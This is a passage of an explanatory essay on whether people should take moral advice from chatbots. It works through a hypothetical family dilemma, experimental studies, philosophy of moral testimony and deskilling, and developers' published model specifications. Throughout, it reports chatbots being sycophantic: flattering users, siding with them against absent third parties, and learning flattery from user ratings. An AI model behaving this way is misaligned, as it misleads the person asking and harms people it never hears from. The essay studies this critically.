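These results complicate the case for chatbots that explain themselves. Dana needs reasons to check a recommendation and to disagree with it sensibly. But reasons also make a bad recommendation more convincing, as they did in Moscow, where the actors and the AI deliberately gave answers that most people reject.

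### Answers or questions

If people follow recommendations too readily, a chatbot that asks questions might be safer. Hardly anyone has tested this on moral decisions. The closest large experiment, by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, mostly tested cognitive biases.

BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial with 3,793 British and American adults. One group had no chatbot. A second could click to consult one, and a third had to exchange at least one message with one before answering. The fourth had to do the same, but with a chatbot instructed to ask reflective questions and not give answers.

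Requiring people to use the chatbot that gave answers worked best against three of the four biases. In one test, participants imagined being a taxi driver who takes the more reliable of two routes, gets stuck behind a truck and makes a passenger miss a flight. Without a chatbot, a bad outcome made people 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route next time, compared with 10 points with the answering chatbot. This bias matters in moral decisions too. If Dana tells her mother and the conversation goes badly, that doesn't mean she should have kept quiet.

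The same chatbot made the fourth bias worse, which shops sometimes exploit by adding a poor option to make an expensive one look good by comparison. The chatbot identified this trick but still recommended the expensive option. The reflective chatbot had no significant effect on any of the four biases.

The trial also included two versions of the trolley problem, one in which someone switches a train to a side track and another in which someone shoves a man off a bridge. Far more people accept the first than the second. The reflective chatbot narrowed this gap by about 14 percentage points, perhaps because its questions made people compare the two cases. BIT describes this as more consistent decision-making. But many philosophers think there is a real moral difference between diverting a train and using a man's body to stop one, so greater consistency isn't necessarily an improvement here.

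All of these results are uncertain because so many people dropped out. Of those without a chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the answering chatbot and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT warns that in the worst case this could reverse some of the findings. Most of the dropout seems to come from having to use a chatbot at all, since the completion rate was only five percentage points lower with the reflective chatbot than with the answering one. Still, these people were answering a survey, and someone as upset as Dana might have less patience with being questioned.

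BIT also gave everyone two new problems that tested the same kinds of bias, this time without chatbots. No group did significantly better or worse than another. A few minutes with a chatbot apparently taught people nothing lasting, whether it gave them answers or asked them questions.

### The brother who isn't there

All of these experiments measured the advice's effects on the person who received it. But Dana's brother may be harmed by bad advice he never sees.

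If the chatbot tells Dana that her brother is manipulating her, she may become surer of herself and less willing to talk things over with him. He gets a cold message, or no message, and doesn't know why. He can't point out that he borrowed less than she thinks or that he has an interview on Thursday. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, because it falls on someone who had no part in the transaction. Dana may meanwhile give the reply a thumbs-up. If the developer trains its next model on such ratings, the training will take into account her satisfaction but not the harm to her brother.

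Who the AI's flattery hurts depends on which way Dana was leaning when she asked. If she wanted to break her promise, her brother loses a chance to explain himself. If she wanted to keep quiet, her mother may lose the rent money. Dana can be hurt too, since her relationship with them suffers, but unlike them, she chose to ask.

In a preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may be why people became less willing to repair the conflict, although the researchers didn't test this by changing only how much a reply mentioned the other person.

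Friends also take sides and hear only one version, but a friend may know the brother and have to face him if the advice turns out badly. Advice based on one person's account doesn't have to favor that person, though. The Reddit readers who condemned those 2,000 posters had read only the posters' own accounts. They had to imagine how the other person saw it, and a chatbot can be trained to do the same.

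A chatbot can consider the absent person without taking his side. Some people who ask for advice are being mistreated, and suggesting that a woman try to see things her partner's way could harm her if he controls her money and reads her messages. Automatic disapproval would be as bad for her as automatic approval is for Dana's brother. A chatbot could tell Dana that lying to her mother would be wrong and that her brother has put her in an unfair position, then ask what he told her about the loans. It could also tell her that it has heard only her account, which would give her a reason to ring him before deciding what he deserves.

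## Should a person take moral advice from a machine?

Even if developers got rid of the flattery and the bad advice, so that Dana's chatbot was nearly always right, some philosophers would still warn her against relying on it. Most of their objections were first made about human advisers, such as priests, parents and friends. An objection is probably too strong if it also implies that Dana shouldn't ask a sensible aunt, but it may be a reason to ask the aunt instead if it applies only to machines.

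### Why people ask for moral advice

Giubilini and Savulescu base their case for an artificial moral advisor on three ways people fall short of their own standards. People don't have the time or mental capacity to take in everything relevant. They misapply principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of someone committed to equality. And they sometimes know what is right and don't do it. Governments make similar mistakes. Outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which had higher rates of illness and death, didn't. A sudden, unfamiliar disease frightens people more than a slow, familiar one. Dana might go wrong in the same way, because the row with her brother is easier to picture than the gradual loss of her mother's savings.

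*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a girl whose friends are playing pranks on a newcomer in her class and insist they are only teasing. The girl isn't impartial. She knows that people make excuses for their friends, but if she tries to correct for this, she may overreact to a harmless joke, so she asks somebody else.

Hardly anyone would object to that. Another of Sliwa's characters, a journalist, is about to leave for a dangerous region and can't decide whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying. Her problem is much like Dana's, and asking a friend whose judgment she trusts seems sensible. Giubilini and Savulescu add that we all sometimes ask ourselves what a person we admire would do.

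Some people have no suitable friend to ask, though it's hard to tell how many. Dana's promise rules out most of the people who know her brother, so she may have to choose between the chatbot and no advice at all. Some of the objections look weaker in that case.

### Autonomy and borrowed reasoning

Giubilini and Savulescu also claim that an advisor that used Dana's own values would strengthen her autonomy, meaning her ability to govern her own life. In a simpler case, a woman wants to avoid factory-farmed meat but chooses a restaurant because its name and the colour of its sign suggest wholesome food. Her choice is guided by the name and sign rather than by her values. Software that checked where the meat came from would let her live by her own principles. If she shared it with her partner, it could also take his values into account when she booked a table for two.

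Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors: A New Perspective from Moral Psychology*, object that people don't have one stable set of values that they could enter into a machine. What people care about shifts with their experiences and the options in front of them, and there is never a moment when they are free of bias and can state their true values. If Dana filled in the questionnaire on the evening her brother hung up on her, she might rank loyalty lower than she would the next morning. The user would therefore be taking orders from an expert with "a transient and noisy snapshot" of her values, and Liu and colleagues don't regard that as governing herself.

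Part of this disagreement is about the word "autonomy". *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making* (Poszler and Lange, 2024), a review of 45 publications, quotes a definition of autonomy as choosing in accord with one's own moral convictions. By that definition, the restaurant software helps a person act autonomously. Followers of Kant think a person governs herself only if she does the moral reasoning, so in their view software that reasons for her can't make her more autonomous, however faithfully it copies her values.

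The Kantian demand seems excessive for the restaurant, since nobody becomes less of a person by not inspecting farms. It is more reasonable for Dana, because she needs to work out how much her promise weighs against her mother's money, and she would have to enter that into the advisor herself. So the autonomy argument works best where a person's values are settled and she lacks facts, which is the bottom of the ladder of help. It is a much weaker defence of recommendations about conflicts like Dana's. Landes and colleagues add the practical worry that people who have set up such an advisor may feel their moral work is done.

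### Knowing what is right without knowing why

A novice who copies a chess program's moves can beat a strong player, but she can't explain the moves, and she will probably lose if her connection drops mid-game. Some philosophers think that a person who takes her moral views from an adviser is in a similar position. They call this moral deference, which means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so, without understanding why.

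*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) describes someone who wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. Nobody minds if she takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but many philosophers think there is a problem if she takes the friend's word that eating them is wrong without asking anything further. Hills thinks she lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities.

Suppose that Dana ought to tell her mother because the rent money is disappearing. To understand this, Dana has to be able to follow that explanation and give it in her own words. She must also be able to work out that she should tell her mother if she learns about the money, and to find the reason if someone tells her only that she should speak. And she must be able to do the same in similar cases, such as one in which a friend begs her to hide a gambling debt from his wife. The chess novice can't do any of this for the bishop.

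Hills gives two reasons why understanding matters. It helps Dana judge the next case correctly, and it makes her action morally worthy, which means that she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one because it is his duty and the other because it is good for business. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He means well and acts rightly, but he isn't responding to what makes the act right. The philosopher Robert Howell worries more about character than about single acts. Someone who takes a moral view on trust may lack the feelings that match it, and the view may stay unconnected to her other beliefs.

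The chess comparison is unfair in one respect, because a novice who copies her moves defeats the purpose of playing, while Dana's mother still keeps the rent if Dana copies good advice. Whether Dana deserves moral credit matters little to her mother.

Hills herself thinks deferring is usually less than ideal but sometimes acceptable. A temperate person can stop at one glass of wine, but someone who can't had better not try. Similarly, some people should exercise their own judgment, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. Jones thinks he should sometimes take women's word for it. A blog post, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), argues that although understanding may be better than mere knowledge, it doesn't follow that anyone would understand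 more by ignoring reliable advice.

Sliwa goes further and argues that there is nothing wrong with moral deference as such. She thinks the usual examples look bad for other reasons. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It's disturbing that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another, a woman with no self-confidence leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. She has given up running her own life, and it would be just as worrying if he chose her clothes and meals. Sreenivasan (2023) agrees that there is nothing shameful in accepting advice from someone who knows what is right when you don't, and thinks people often should accept it.

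This is a good defence of asking a wise friend, but it probably doesn't extend to today's chatbots, because it depends on the adviser knowing better. Sliwa holds that nobody should settle a controversial question by trusting one adviser, just as the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one of the experts who disagree. The Reddit tests showed that chatbots can disagree in the same way. Sliwa also argues that a person who distrusts her own impartiality should sometimes stop thinking once she has advice, because more thinking gives her bias another chance to affect her decision. That works if the adviser doesn't share the bias. A sycophantic chatbot picks up Dana's bias from her message, so if she deferred to it, she would partly be deferring to her own bias without knowing it.

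Hills's objection mostly doesn't apply to advice that comes with reasons. She has nothing against people assessing what an adviser tells them, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that telling people things can give them understanding when the exchange is cooperative and not mostly deferential. A chess program that shows the novice how her own move would lose the bishop is coaching her. Similarly, "tell her, because she's lending rent money that he can't pay back" gives Dana two claims to check and something to say to her brother. But people can hear a reason without understanding it, and the Moscow experiment showed that a sentence or two of philosophy can make a bad answer convincing. One test, based on the abilities Hills describes, is whether Dana can say how the advice should change if her mother were rich. If she can, she has probably understood it.

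Moral deference is mainly a concern when a machine decides for someone or recommends an action without giving reasons. It is much less of a concern when the machine offers facts, questions or a list of considerations, since Dana must still draw the conclusion. Writing the message is an unusual case, because Dana may understand why her mother should know and still send a sentence that she can't explain when her mother calls to ask what it meant. None of this is specific to machines, since someone who obeys a priest or an aunt without asking why is deferring just as much.

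### Losing the practice

Deferring once about a difficult brother is different from deferring habitually. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) defends a moderate suspicion of moral deference. As Landes and colleagues summarize her argument, a community works out its morals together, so each member has a duty to use her own judgment, and those who always defer leave that work to others. They will also repeat their advisers' mistakes.

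A habit of deferring might also cause moral deskilling, which is the loss of the ability to judge moral situations through lack of practice. Landes and colleagues take this argument from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who made it in 2015 and later worked with Liu on the paper about moral psychology. No rule settles every case, so acting well depends on noticing which features of a situation matter, and people learn to do that through practice. If a machine does it for them, they lose the practice and get worse at it. If the machine then becomes unavailable, they may be worse off than if they had never used it. This could happen to Dana even with her phone on her, because when her mother asked mid-conversation whether her brother was all right, she had to say something before she could consult it.

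Vallor argues that moral skill is part of having a good character, whereas reading a map is valuable only for getting somewhere. A driver who can no longer read a paper map may have gained something more useful, but if Dana lost moral skill and became an excellent cook, the cooking wouldn't make up for the loss.

The evidence that Landes and colleagues cite is mixed and concerns skills other than moral judgment. One study linked constant GPS use to a decline in people's sense of direction. Another found that professional Go players improved after watching AI programs play. The obvious difference is that a driver just follows the directions, while a Go player studies the AI's move and tries to understand why it works.

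Neither study provides much evidence about moral judgment. Poszler and Lange list moral deskilling among the expected long-term consequences of systems that help with ethical decisions, but they don't measure it. Although BIT's trial found no lasting effect either way, participants used a chatbot for only a few minutes, which is far too short a time to lose a skill.

A driver can hand over nearly all her route-finding, but, reassuringly, nobody hands over nearly all her moral judgment. Dana decides many times a day whether to interrupt, own up or let something pass, and it wouldn't occur to her to ask a chatbot. It is more worrying that a loss of moral skill can be harder to detect. A driver who has lost her sense of direction finds out when she gets lost, but someone who has stopped noticing when she hurts people may never find out, because noticing is the ability she has lost. The Go study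 isn't a strong reason for optimism either, because a game of Go has a clear winner and a player who has learned the wrong lesson will soon lose, while Dana may never know whether the advice she took was good.

The best reply to Vallor is that taking advice can itself be practice. Landes and colleagues think this happens when the advice leaves the user something to work out. A historian can tell a student about the rise of the Ottoman Turks and the sack of Constantinople in the Fourth Crusade, but the student has to connect these events herself before she understands why the city eventually fell. Sliwa compares moral judgment to reading X-rays. A trainee who asks an experienced colleague about the doubtful ones gradually learns to see what the colleague sees. But the trainee has already looked at the X-ray before asking. Similarly, Dana gets both practice and correction, rather than mostly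 just an answer, if she writes down what she would do and why before she asks the chatbot.

People don't always get better at moral decisions by practising without advice. A woman who feels guilty whenever she refuses her father anything has practised that reaction since childhood, and more practice won't get rid of it.

Deskilling is an obvious danger when a chatbot decides or recommends, but it is also a danger when the chatbot gives more limited help. Vallor wants people to keep the skill of noticing things like the fact that Dana's promise might cover only the lost job and not the loans. A chatbot that points this out has done the noticing for Dana, even if it leaves the conclusion to her, and a well-aimed question can do the same. So a developer can't avoid the problem just by forbidding its chatbot to make recommendations. Supplying facts about unemployment benefits doesn't pose this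 risk, but writing the message does, because people also need practice at apologizing and breaking bad news.

People can also rely too heavily on human advisers. Sliwa describes a woman who takes every hard moral decision to her mother. But mothers and friends get tired and eventually tell her to work it out for herself. Liu and colleagues point out that a good mentor knows when to step back, while a machine built to give moral advice is always available to give more. Some users might even come to feel that deciding without it is wrong. This makes deskilling a more serious objection to chatbots than to friends. Developers could reduce the difference by having a chatbot ask for the user's own view first, especially when she has brought it several similar quarrels.

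### Dana still has to judge the advice

Suppose an advisor tells Dana to speak to her mother today. Liu and colleagues argue that deciding whether to accept this advice is itself a moral judgment, and that she will make it with the same fondness for her brother and dread of a row that distorted her thinking before. The biases that the advisor was supposed to correct therefore determine whether she listens to it.

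They compare Dana's position with that of Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest, he already knows roughly what that priest will say, so by choosing an adviser he has partly chosen the advice. Dana does something similar when she picks an app or decides how to word her question.

Liu and colleagues support their argument with research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept information that suits one's outlook and attack information that doesn't. More education doesn't seem to reduce it. One set of studies found that people were more willing to act on an AI's judgment when it fitted their political and moral intuitions. Liu and colleagues predict that an AI advisor would end up encouraging people in the views they already held, because they would follow the advice they liked and ignore the rest. If the advisor also learned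 from what they accepted, it would give them more and more of what they liked. This prediction, published in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, describes fairly accurately how training on users' ratings encourages sycophancy.

They also make a more philosophical version of the argument, which goes back to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. To tell good moral advice from bad, Dana must already know what good advice is. If she does, she has little need for the advice.

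This second argument is too strong, because people can often recognize an answer they couldn't have found, as happens with crossword clues. If someone points out to Dana that she promised to keep quiet about the job but never said anything about loans, she may see at once that this is true and that it matters.

The psychological prediction is partly right, since people do prefer an adviser that flatters them. But Wolff's randomly assigned advice shifted choices in both directions, which wouldn't have happened if people had accepted only what suited them. Bias seems to weaken the effect of advice without eliminating it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that advice might still help, partly because it can be easier to judge something outside ourselves than our own dispositions. Dana can reread a recommendation on the screen and ask what would have to be true for it to be wrong, which is harder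 to do with a feeling of dread.

Motivated reasoning affects every rung of the ladder. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people resisted facts about evolution and global warming, so Dana could also resist a fact about her brother's debts. Asking her questions doesn't avoid the problem, because she may slant her answers in her own favour.

Bias can interfere least when Dana simply obeys the advice, but that is what Hills would least like her to do. Hills wants her to assess the advice, and bias can affect that assessment. Whether obeying or assessing is riskier depends on why Dana is asking. If she already knows what is right and is looking for a way out, more assessment will probably help her find one, so she should act on good advice before she talks herself out of it. If she really doesn't know how the promise compares with the rent, she should examine the advice closely.

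The same difficulty arises with human advisers, such as the priest in Sartre's own example. A machine makes it easier to keep asking until people get the answer they want. Dana has only one aunt, who will remember their last conversation, but Dana can ask a chatbot the same question in a new chat as often as she likes.

### An adviser with nothing to lose

Even when a stranger's advice is good, people sometimes feel like answering, "Who are you to tell me?" They are questioning the adviser's standing, or what entitles someone to advise them. A friend usually has some experience of life, a stake in what happens, and a reputation to lose if the advice is terrible, while a chatbot arguably has none of these.

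Scientific American points out that ChatGPT can't draw on lived experience, and describes a study that suggests why this might matter. Before a round of speed dates, students saw either a profile of the person they were about to meet or another student's account of the experience. Those who read the account predicted more accurately how the date would go, though students had expected the profile to be the better guide. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also treats first-hand experience as important for moral understanding. A friend who once broke her own brother's confidence can tell Dana what it was like to be with her family afterwards.

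The speed-dating study can also be read in the chatbot's favour, because the account helped students who only read about the experience. An LLM has learned from many such accounts and could pass on what people said about broken promises. But it couldn't truthfully add "and I still regret it", and Dana may not be able to tell whether it is reporting what people went through or making up something plausible. But experience doesn't make someone a good adviser. In another study that Scientific American describes, people learning a word game did no better with advice from top scorers than with advice from low scorers.

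A stake in the outcome can make an adviser more careful, but it can also bias the advice. A friend who tells Dana to speak may have to comfort her if it goes badly, and may lose the brother's friendship, while an aunt who has also lent him money has a reason to want the secret out, whatever is best for Dana. One of Sliwa's main reasons for asking someone else is that they don't share our interests. A chatbot's distance from the user's life makes it a poor companion, but could make it a fairer judge if its developers can stop it from taking the user's side. Newspaper columnists and helpline volunteers don't share a life with the people they advise either, and few people think this makes their advice illegitimate.

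A friend's clearest advantage over a chatbot is accountability. In a talk, *Moral Testimony and Moral Responsibility*, Hills asks whether a person who trusts someone's moral word can pass the blame, or the job of justifying what she did, to the speaker. She considers three ways responsibility might transfer, and ends with an account on which the two people act together. Friends could at least conceivably do that. A friend who talked Dana into telling her mother might go with her to see her brother and say, "Be angry with me too." The friend would then share the moral remainder, the apology and help that Dana owes him. A chatbot can write an apology, but it gives up nothing by making it, and her brother would be right to think it worthless. Poszler and Lange list "moral responsibility gaps" among the expected consequences of such systems. Dana's brother could face one if she blamed the chatbot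 and its maker replied that the decision was hers.

Dana can close most of that gap by not blaming the chatbot. "It told me to" wouldn't satisfy her mother, and "my friend told me to" would be only slightly better. Sliwa describes a woman who takes every hard decision to her mother so that she can blame her mother afterwards, and thinks this woman isn't asking for advice.

An adviser's standing makes no difference to facts, since a figure for unemployment benefit is right or wrong whoever supplies it. It makes little difference to questions, or to considerations that Dana can check. In Landes and colleagues' variant of the joke about Sonja's statistics, she only mishears gibberish from a colleague's speech software, which has no standing, and still finds a real error. Standing begins to matter when the adviser recommends something that Dana can't check, and it matters more if she lets the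 adviser decide. It may matter most when the chatbot writes the message. Dana's mother expects to hear about her son from Dana, and if she learned that a machine had chosen the words, she might feel that Dana had sent a stranger to tell her.

Scientific American advises people who consult a chatbot to ask a friend as well. It reports that people who avoid this because they expect an awkward conversation, or don't want to be a burden, tend to underestimate how much they will enjoy talking seriously with their friends. So some people who think they have nobody to ask may be wrong. Dana could ask the friend who has never met her family, without naming her brother, and might learn that the friend once kept a similar secret for too long.

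## Who may decide what values a widely used moral adviser has?

A friend who thinks family secrets always do harm will probably tell Dana to speak up. The friend may give the same advice to a dozen people in her life, and some of them will know her well enough to discount it. A chatbot with the same leaning could give that advice to millions of people, few of whom would know about the leaning.

Scale also changes the pattern of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people with Dana's problem each ask a different friend, and each friend has a 10% chance of giving bad advice. About 100 of them get bad advice. Now suppose they all ask one chatbot that gives bad advice on 10% of problems. If Dana's problem is one of those, nearly all 1,000 get bad advice, and otherwise hardly anyone does. The average rate of bad advice is the same, but people learn from seeing how things went for a neighbor who chose differently,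 and with the chatbot there may be no such neighbor. But a developer can correct a chatbot for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Does shared advice make people more alike?

If everyone consults the same few chatbots, people's moral judgments might converge. This would happen only if the chatbots gave different people similar advice, people followed it, and the effect lasted when they judged for themselves.

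There is some evidence that a single model gives different people similar advice. In the kidney experiments, each model's choices varied much less than people's did. But different models often disagreed about the Reddit posts, so users of one app might become more alike without everyone doing so. Flattery also works against convergence, because if Dana and her brother both consult a flattering chatbot, each may come away surer of being right and further from the other than before.

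People follow advice to some extent, but this doesn't always make their choices more alike. In Wolff's figures, about 37% of choices made without advice were egoistic, so two random people would choose differently roughly 47% of the time (2 × 0.37 × 0.63). Altruistic advice from an AI lowered the egoistic share to 31% and the chance of a difference to 43%. Egoistic advice raised the share to 50% and the chance of a difference to 50%, the highest it can be. So identical advice made people slightly more alike when it agreed with the majority and slightly less alike when it didn't. Even the smaller shift, of six percentage points, would change 60,000 decisions among a million people.

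Lasting convergence in people's moral judgments is still a conjecture. BIT found no lasting effect from a few minutes with a chatbot, and none of these researchers followed a population for years. Fileva's argument that a community works out its morals together is a reason to mind convergence, but it isn't evidence that convergence is happening.

### Choosing what to list

Even if a developer has its chatbot only list considerations and leave the conclusion to the user, the way the chatbot groups them can favor one side. Suppose it gives Dana four points, three of which favor silence: she made a promise, her brother would be humiliated, he might never trust her again, and her mother would want to know. The chatbot could just as accurately combine the first three into "your promise and your relationship with your brother" and divide the last into her mother's savings, her right to an honest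 answer, and her chance to help her son. Three of the four points would then favor speaking, although the facts are the same.

The wording matters too, since "confidence" sounds more worth keeping than "secret", and "borrowing from your mother" sounds better than "taking her money". Any list short enough to read will leave out some considerations. Dana's aunt would want it to mention that he is the eldest son, which might not occur to a developer in California. Even refusing to answer favors whatever Dana would have done anyway, which at the moment is keeping quiet.

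Some lists are still less biased than others, just as a referee who grew up supporting one of the teams can be much fairer than its manager. One could check the chatbot's list by asking Dana and her aunt whether it states each of their views as they would state them. The chatbot can also disclose its assumptions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec. When a user compares job offers, the model may take into account that she once said she wanted predictable hours, provided it tells her it is doing so and lets her correct it. Similarly, a chatbot could tell Dana, "I'm assuming that your promise covered the loans."

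But even-handedness has a limit, because somebody has to decide which views deserve a fair hearing. The aunt's view about eldest sons probably does. Many people believe that a wife owes her husband obedience, but few developers would want a chatbot to present that view to a frightened woman as one of two reasonable positions. Making models more intelligent won't settle where to draw this line, because, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

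### What developers want from their models

OpenAI is wary of deciding moral questions for everyone. It wants its models to put its own rules first, then the instructions of developers who build apps on its models, then those of users. OpenAI argues that training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

A few rules are fixed, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. The rest are defaults, some easier to change than others. Dana can change the chatbot's tone just by writing differently, but she can change its objectivity only by explicitly asking it to, for instance, argue her brother's side. Infobae reports that OpenAI kept this distinction when it revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. The model shouldn't adopt a point of view merely because the user seems to want to hear it. If OpenAI's models reliably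 behaved this way, much of the sycophancy problem would disappear.

The revision groups the Spec's guidance under five values: doing what people actually mean, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping users make their own decisions, and acting with care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the first is the foundation.

These values can conflict in ordinary cases. In one of OpenAI's examples from before the revision, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first making the user justify the business ethically. Suppose Dana's brother wants help wording a request to their mother for another loan, and she doesn't know that he is out of work. By analogy with the tobacco case, the chatbot should write the request without comment, but minimizing harm and being honest might require it to say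 something. The loan request is a difficult case, and the blogger thezvi complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in such cases.

OpenAI takes moral positions, despite what it says about adjudicating. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the model. OpenAI gave this section the highest level of authority, so users can't override it. The rule is probably good, but it reflects a view about how people should live, and someone who would rather confide only in a chatbot may not share that view.

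Anthropic puts more weight on character than OpenAI does. Its constitution relies mainly on Claude's judgment, with a few fixed rules. Anthropic asks Claude to be balanced on contested questions and careful about promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people at once. It also wants Claude to act in ways that people from very different traditions could accept, and to avoid making the world's cultures more uniform. Anthropic therefore takes the worry about scale seriously, but it relies on the same system that has the influence to show restraint. Thezvi thinks the October revision, which kept OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action, widened the gap between the two companies.

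Each approach has a drawback. Character might help a model deal sensibly with the brother's request, which no one had written a rule for. But if Claude simply wrote the message, an outsider would struggle to show that it had violated the constitution, because "use good judgment" permits a lot. Published rules are easier to check, and OpenAI says that they help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic found sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships.

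### Mirroring the user's values

Anthropic has also studied which values Claude expresses in practice. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used software to examine more than 300,000 conversations and identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies, counting anything that a reply treated as worth caring about, from clarity to harm prevention. When people asked for relationship advice, Claude tended to emphasize "healthy boundaries". That phrase may seem neutral to a therapist, but Dana's aunt might hear it as a claim that grown children owe their parents less than she thinks.

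Claude mostly supported the values that users expressed, and strongly resisted them in about 3% of the conversations. Whether 3% is too low depends on how many users expressed values that deserved resistance, which the figure doesn't measure. If 3% of users wanted help with cruelty and Claude resisted all of them, 3% would be the right rate. Many of the conversations also had little to do with moral decisions. For example, a user who asked for a professional tone in a cover letter counted as expressing a value. The data come from early 2025 and from models that Anthropic has since replaced.

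Supporting a user's values can be a form of respect. If Dana says loyalty matters most to her, a chatbot that starts from loyalty will be more useful to her than one that starts from the goal of maximizing total happiness. A company also has no obvious right to replace her values with its own.

But mirroring fails Dana when she is unsure of her values or when, as Liu and colleagues warned, they shift from one day to the next. It also ignores everyone except the user. If a chatbot adopts the values of a man who thinks his wife should obey him, it respects him at her expense, and its developer has given up a responsibility that it can't pass to him. With Dana, a chatbot would do better to accept loyalty as her starting point and ask what loyalty to her mother requires, which takes her value seriously and still gives her something to think about.

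### What the public accepts

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate uses of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). They also ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. Each person rated only 12 of the 100 items, so about 70 people rated each one.

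| Use of AI | Acceptability | Saw a benefit | Saw a risk | Thought it reduced accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying automatically to social messages | 4.43 | 56% | 21% | 31% |
| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 62% | 37% | 20% |
| Helping to resolve personal conflicts | 3.79 | 46% | 34% | 45% |
| Relationship advice, followed without asking a human | 3.52 | 22% | 75% | 48% |
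| Choosing a career and making major life decisions | 3.29 | 26% | 74% | 49% |
| Spiritual guidance | 3.03 | 27% | 33% | 20% |
| Deciding which friends to keep | 2.21 | 11% | 64% | 56% |
| Justifying a decision by citing AI advice | 2.08 | 5% | 34% | 81% |

Help with personal conflicts scored just below the neutral point of 4, but with about 70 raters the difference could easily be due to chance. An average near 4 could also mean that some people warmly approve and others strongly object. People were much less willing to accept AI that decides which friends to keep, though the wording of the items contributes to such gaps. The phrases "without human consultation" and "relying on" suggest overdependence, so we can't tell from the ratings what people think of relationship advice itself. The lowest rating in the table fits the earlier worry about accountability. Few people would accept the study's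 own example, "I'm breaking up with you because my AI recommended it".

The researchers could predict the average ratings closely from the five qualities. For personal uses, their formula starts at 3.90, adds 2.72 times the share of people who saw a benefit, and subtracts 1.04 times the share who saw a risk, 1.16 times the share for dishonesty, 1.59 times the share for unnaturalness, and 0.11 times the share for reduced accountability. It predicts a rating of 4.01 for help with conflicts, a little above the actual 3.79. If another 20 people in 100 saw a benefit, the prediction would rise by about half a point. This doesn't prove that showing people a benefit would make them approve. The same people ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, and someone who already approves of a use may tick "benefit" more readily. When the researchers corrected for this, the share of the variation in average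 ratings they could predict across all 100 uses fell from 91% to 47%.

People might object less to AI that checks whether someone has followed an agreed rule than to AI that decides what is right. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested this with invented companies. In most of their experiments, participants read that either an AI or a human was making sure a company met ethical standards, and that cheating could be profitable. Participants preferred the companies that used an AI. For a bank, the average rating was 5.24 out of 7 with an AI and 4.21 with a human, and people suspected the AI less of ulterior motives.

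The last experiment compared the two roles directly by asking 302 Americans whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labor standards and 34.5 when it was to create them. So people trusted AI more to apply standards than to create them, but even for applying them they didn't prefer it to a human. This weakens the paper's general claim that people prefer AI in such roles, although the question also differed from the one about buying shoes or choosing a bank.

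The distinction only partly helps Dana. A chatbot could check whether a draft message contains a lie, much as an AI might check a supplier's records, but there is no rulebook for weighing a promise to a brother against a mother's savings. The reason people gave for trusting the AI is also less reassuring in her case, because even though a chatbot has no bonus to gain, its developer may want her to keep using it. OpenAI at least acknowledges this temptation by saying that it doesn't design responses to increase revenue, or to keep people talking when that does them no good.

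### Who should decide?

The developer already decides a great deal, since it trains the model and can fix the model's mistakes. It also has the expertise, and it can publish its rules for others to criticize. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Spec, and dozens of people have contributed text. But Dana's mother has no say, nobody elected the people who do, and they work for a company that earns more if users like the answers. A person who dislikes one chatbot's values can switch to another chatbot, but only if she notices those values, and Dana's brother can't switch the chatbot that Dana consults.

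A second answer is that each user should decide for herself, as Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would allow within its moral filters. This protects individual autonomy and prevents any one company from imposing its outlook. The main difficulty is again that advice about a conflict affects people, like the brother, who didn't choose its values. Many users would also never change the settings, so whoever sets the defaults would decide for them, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) conceded that its defaults wouldn't work for everyone.

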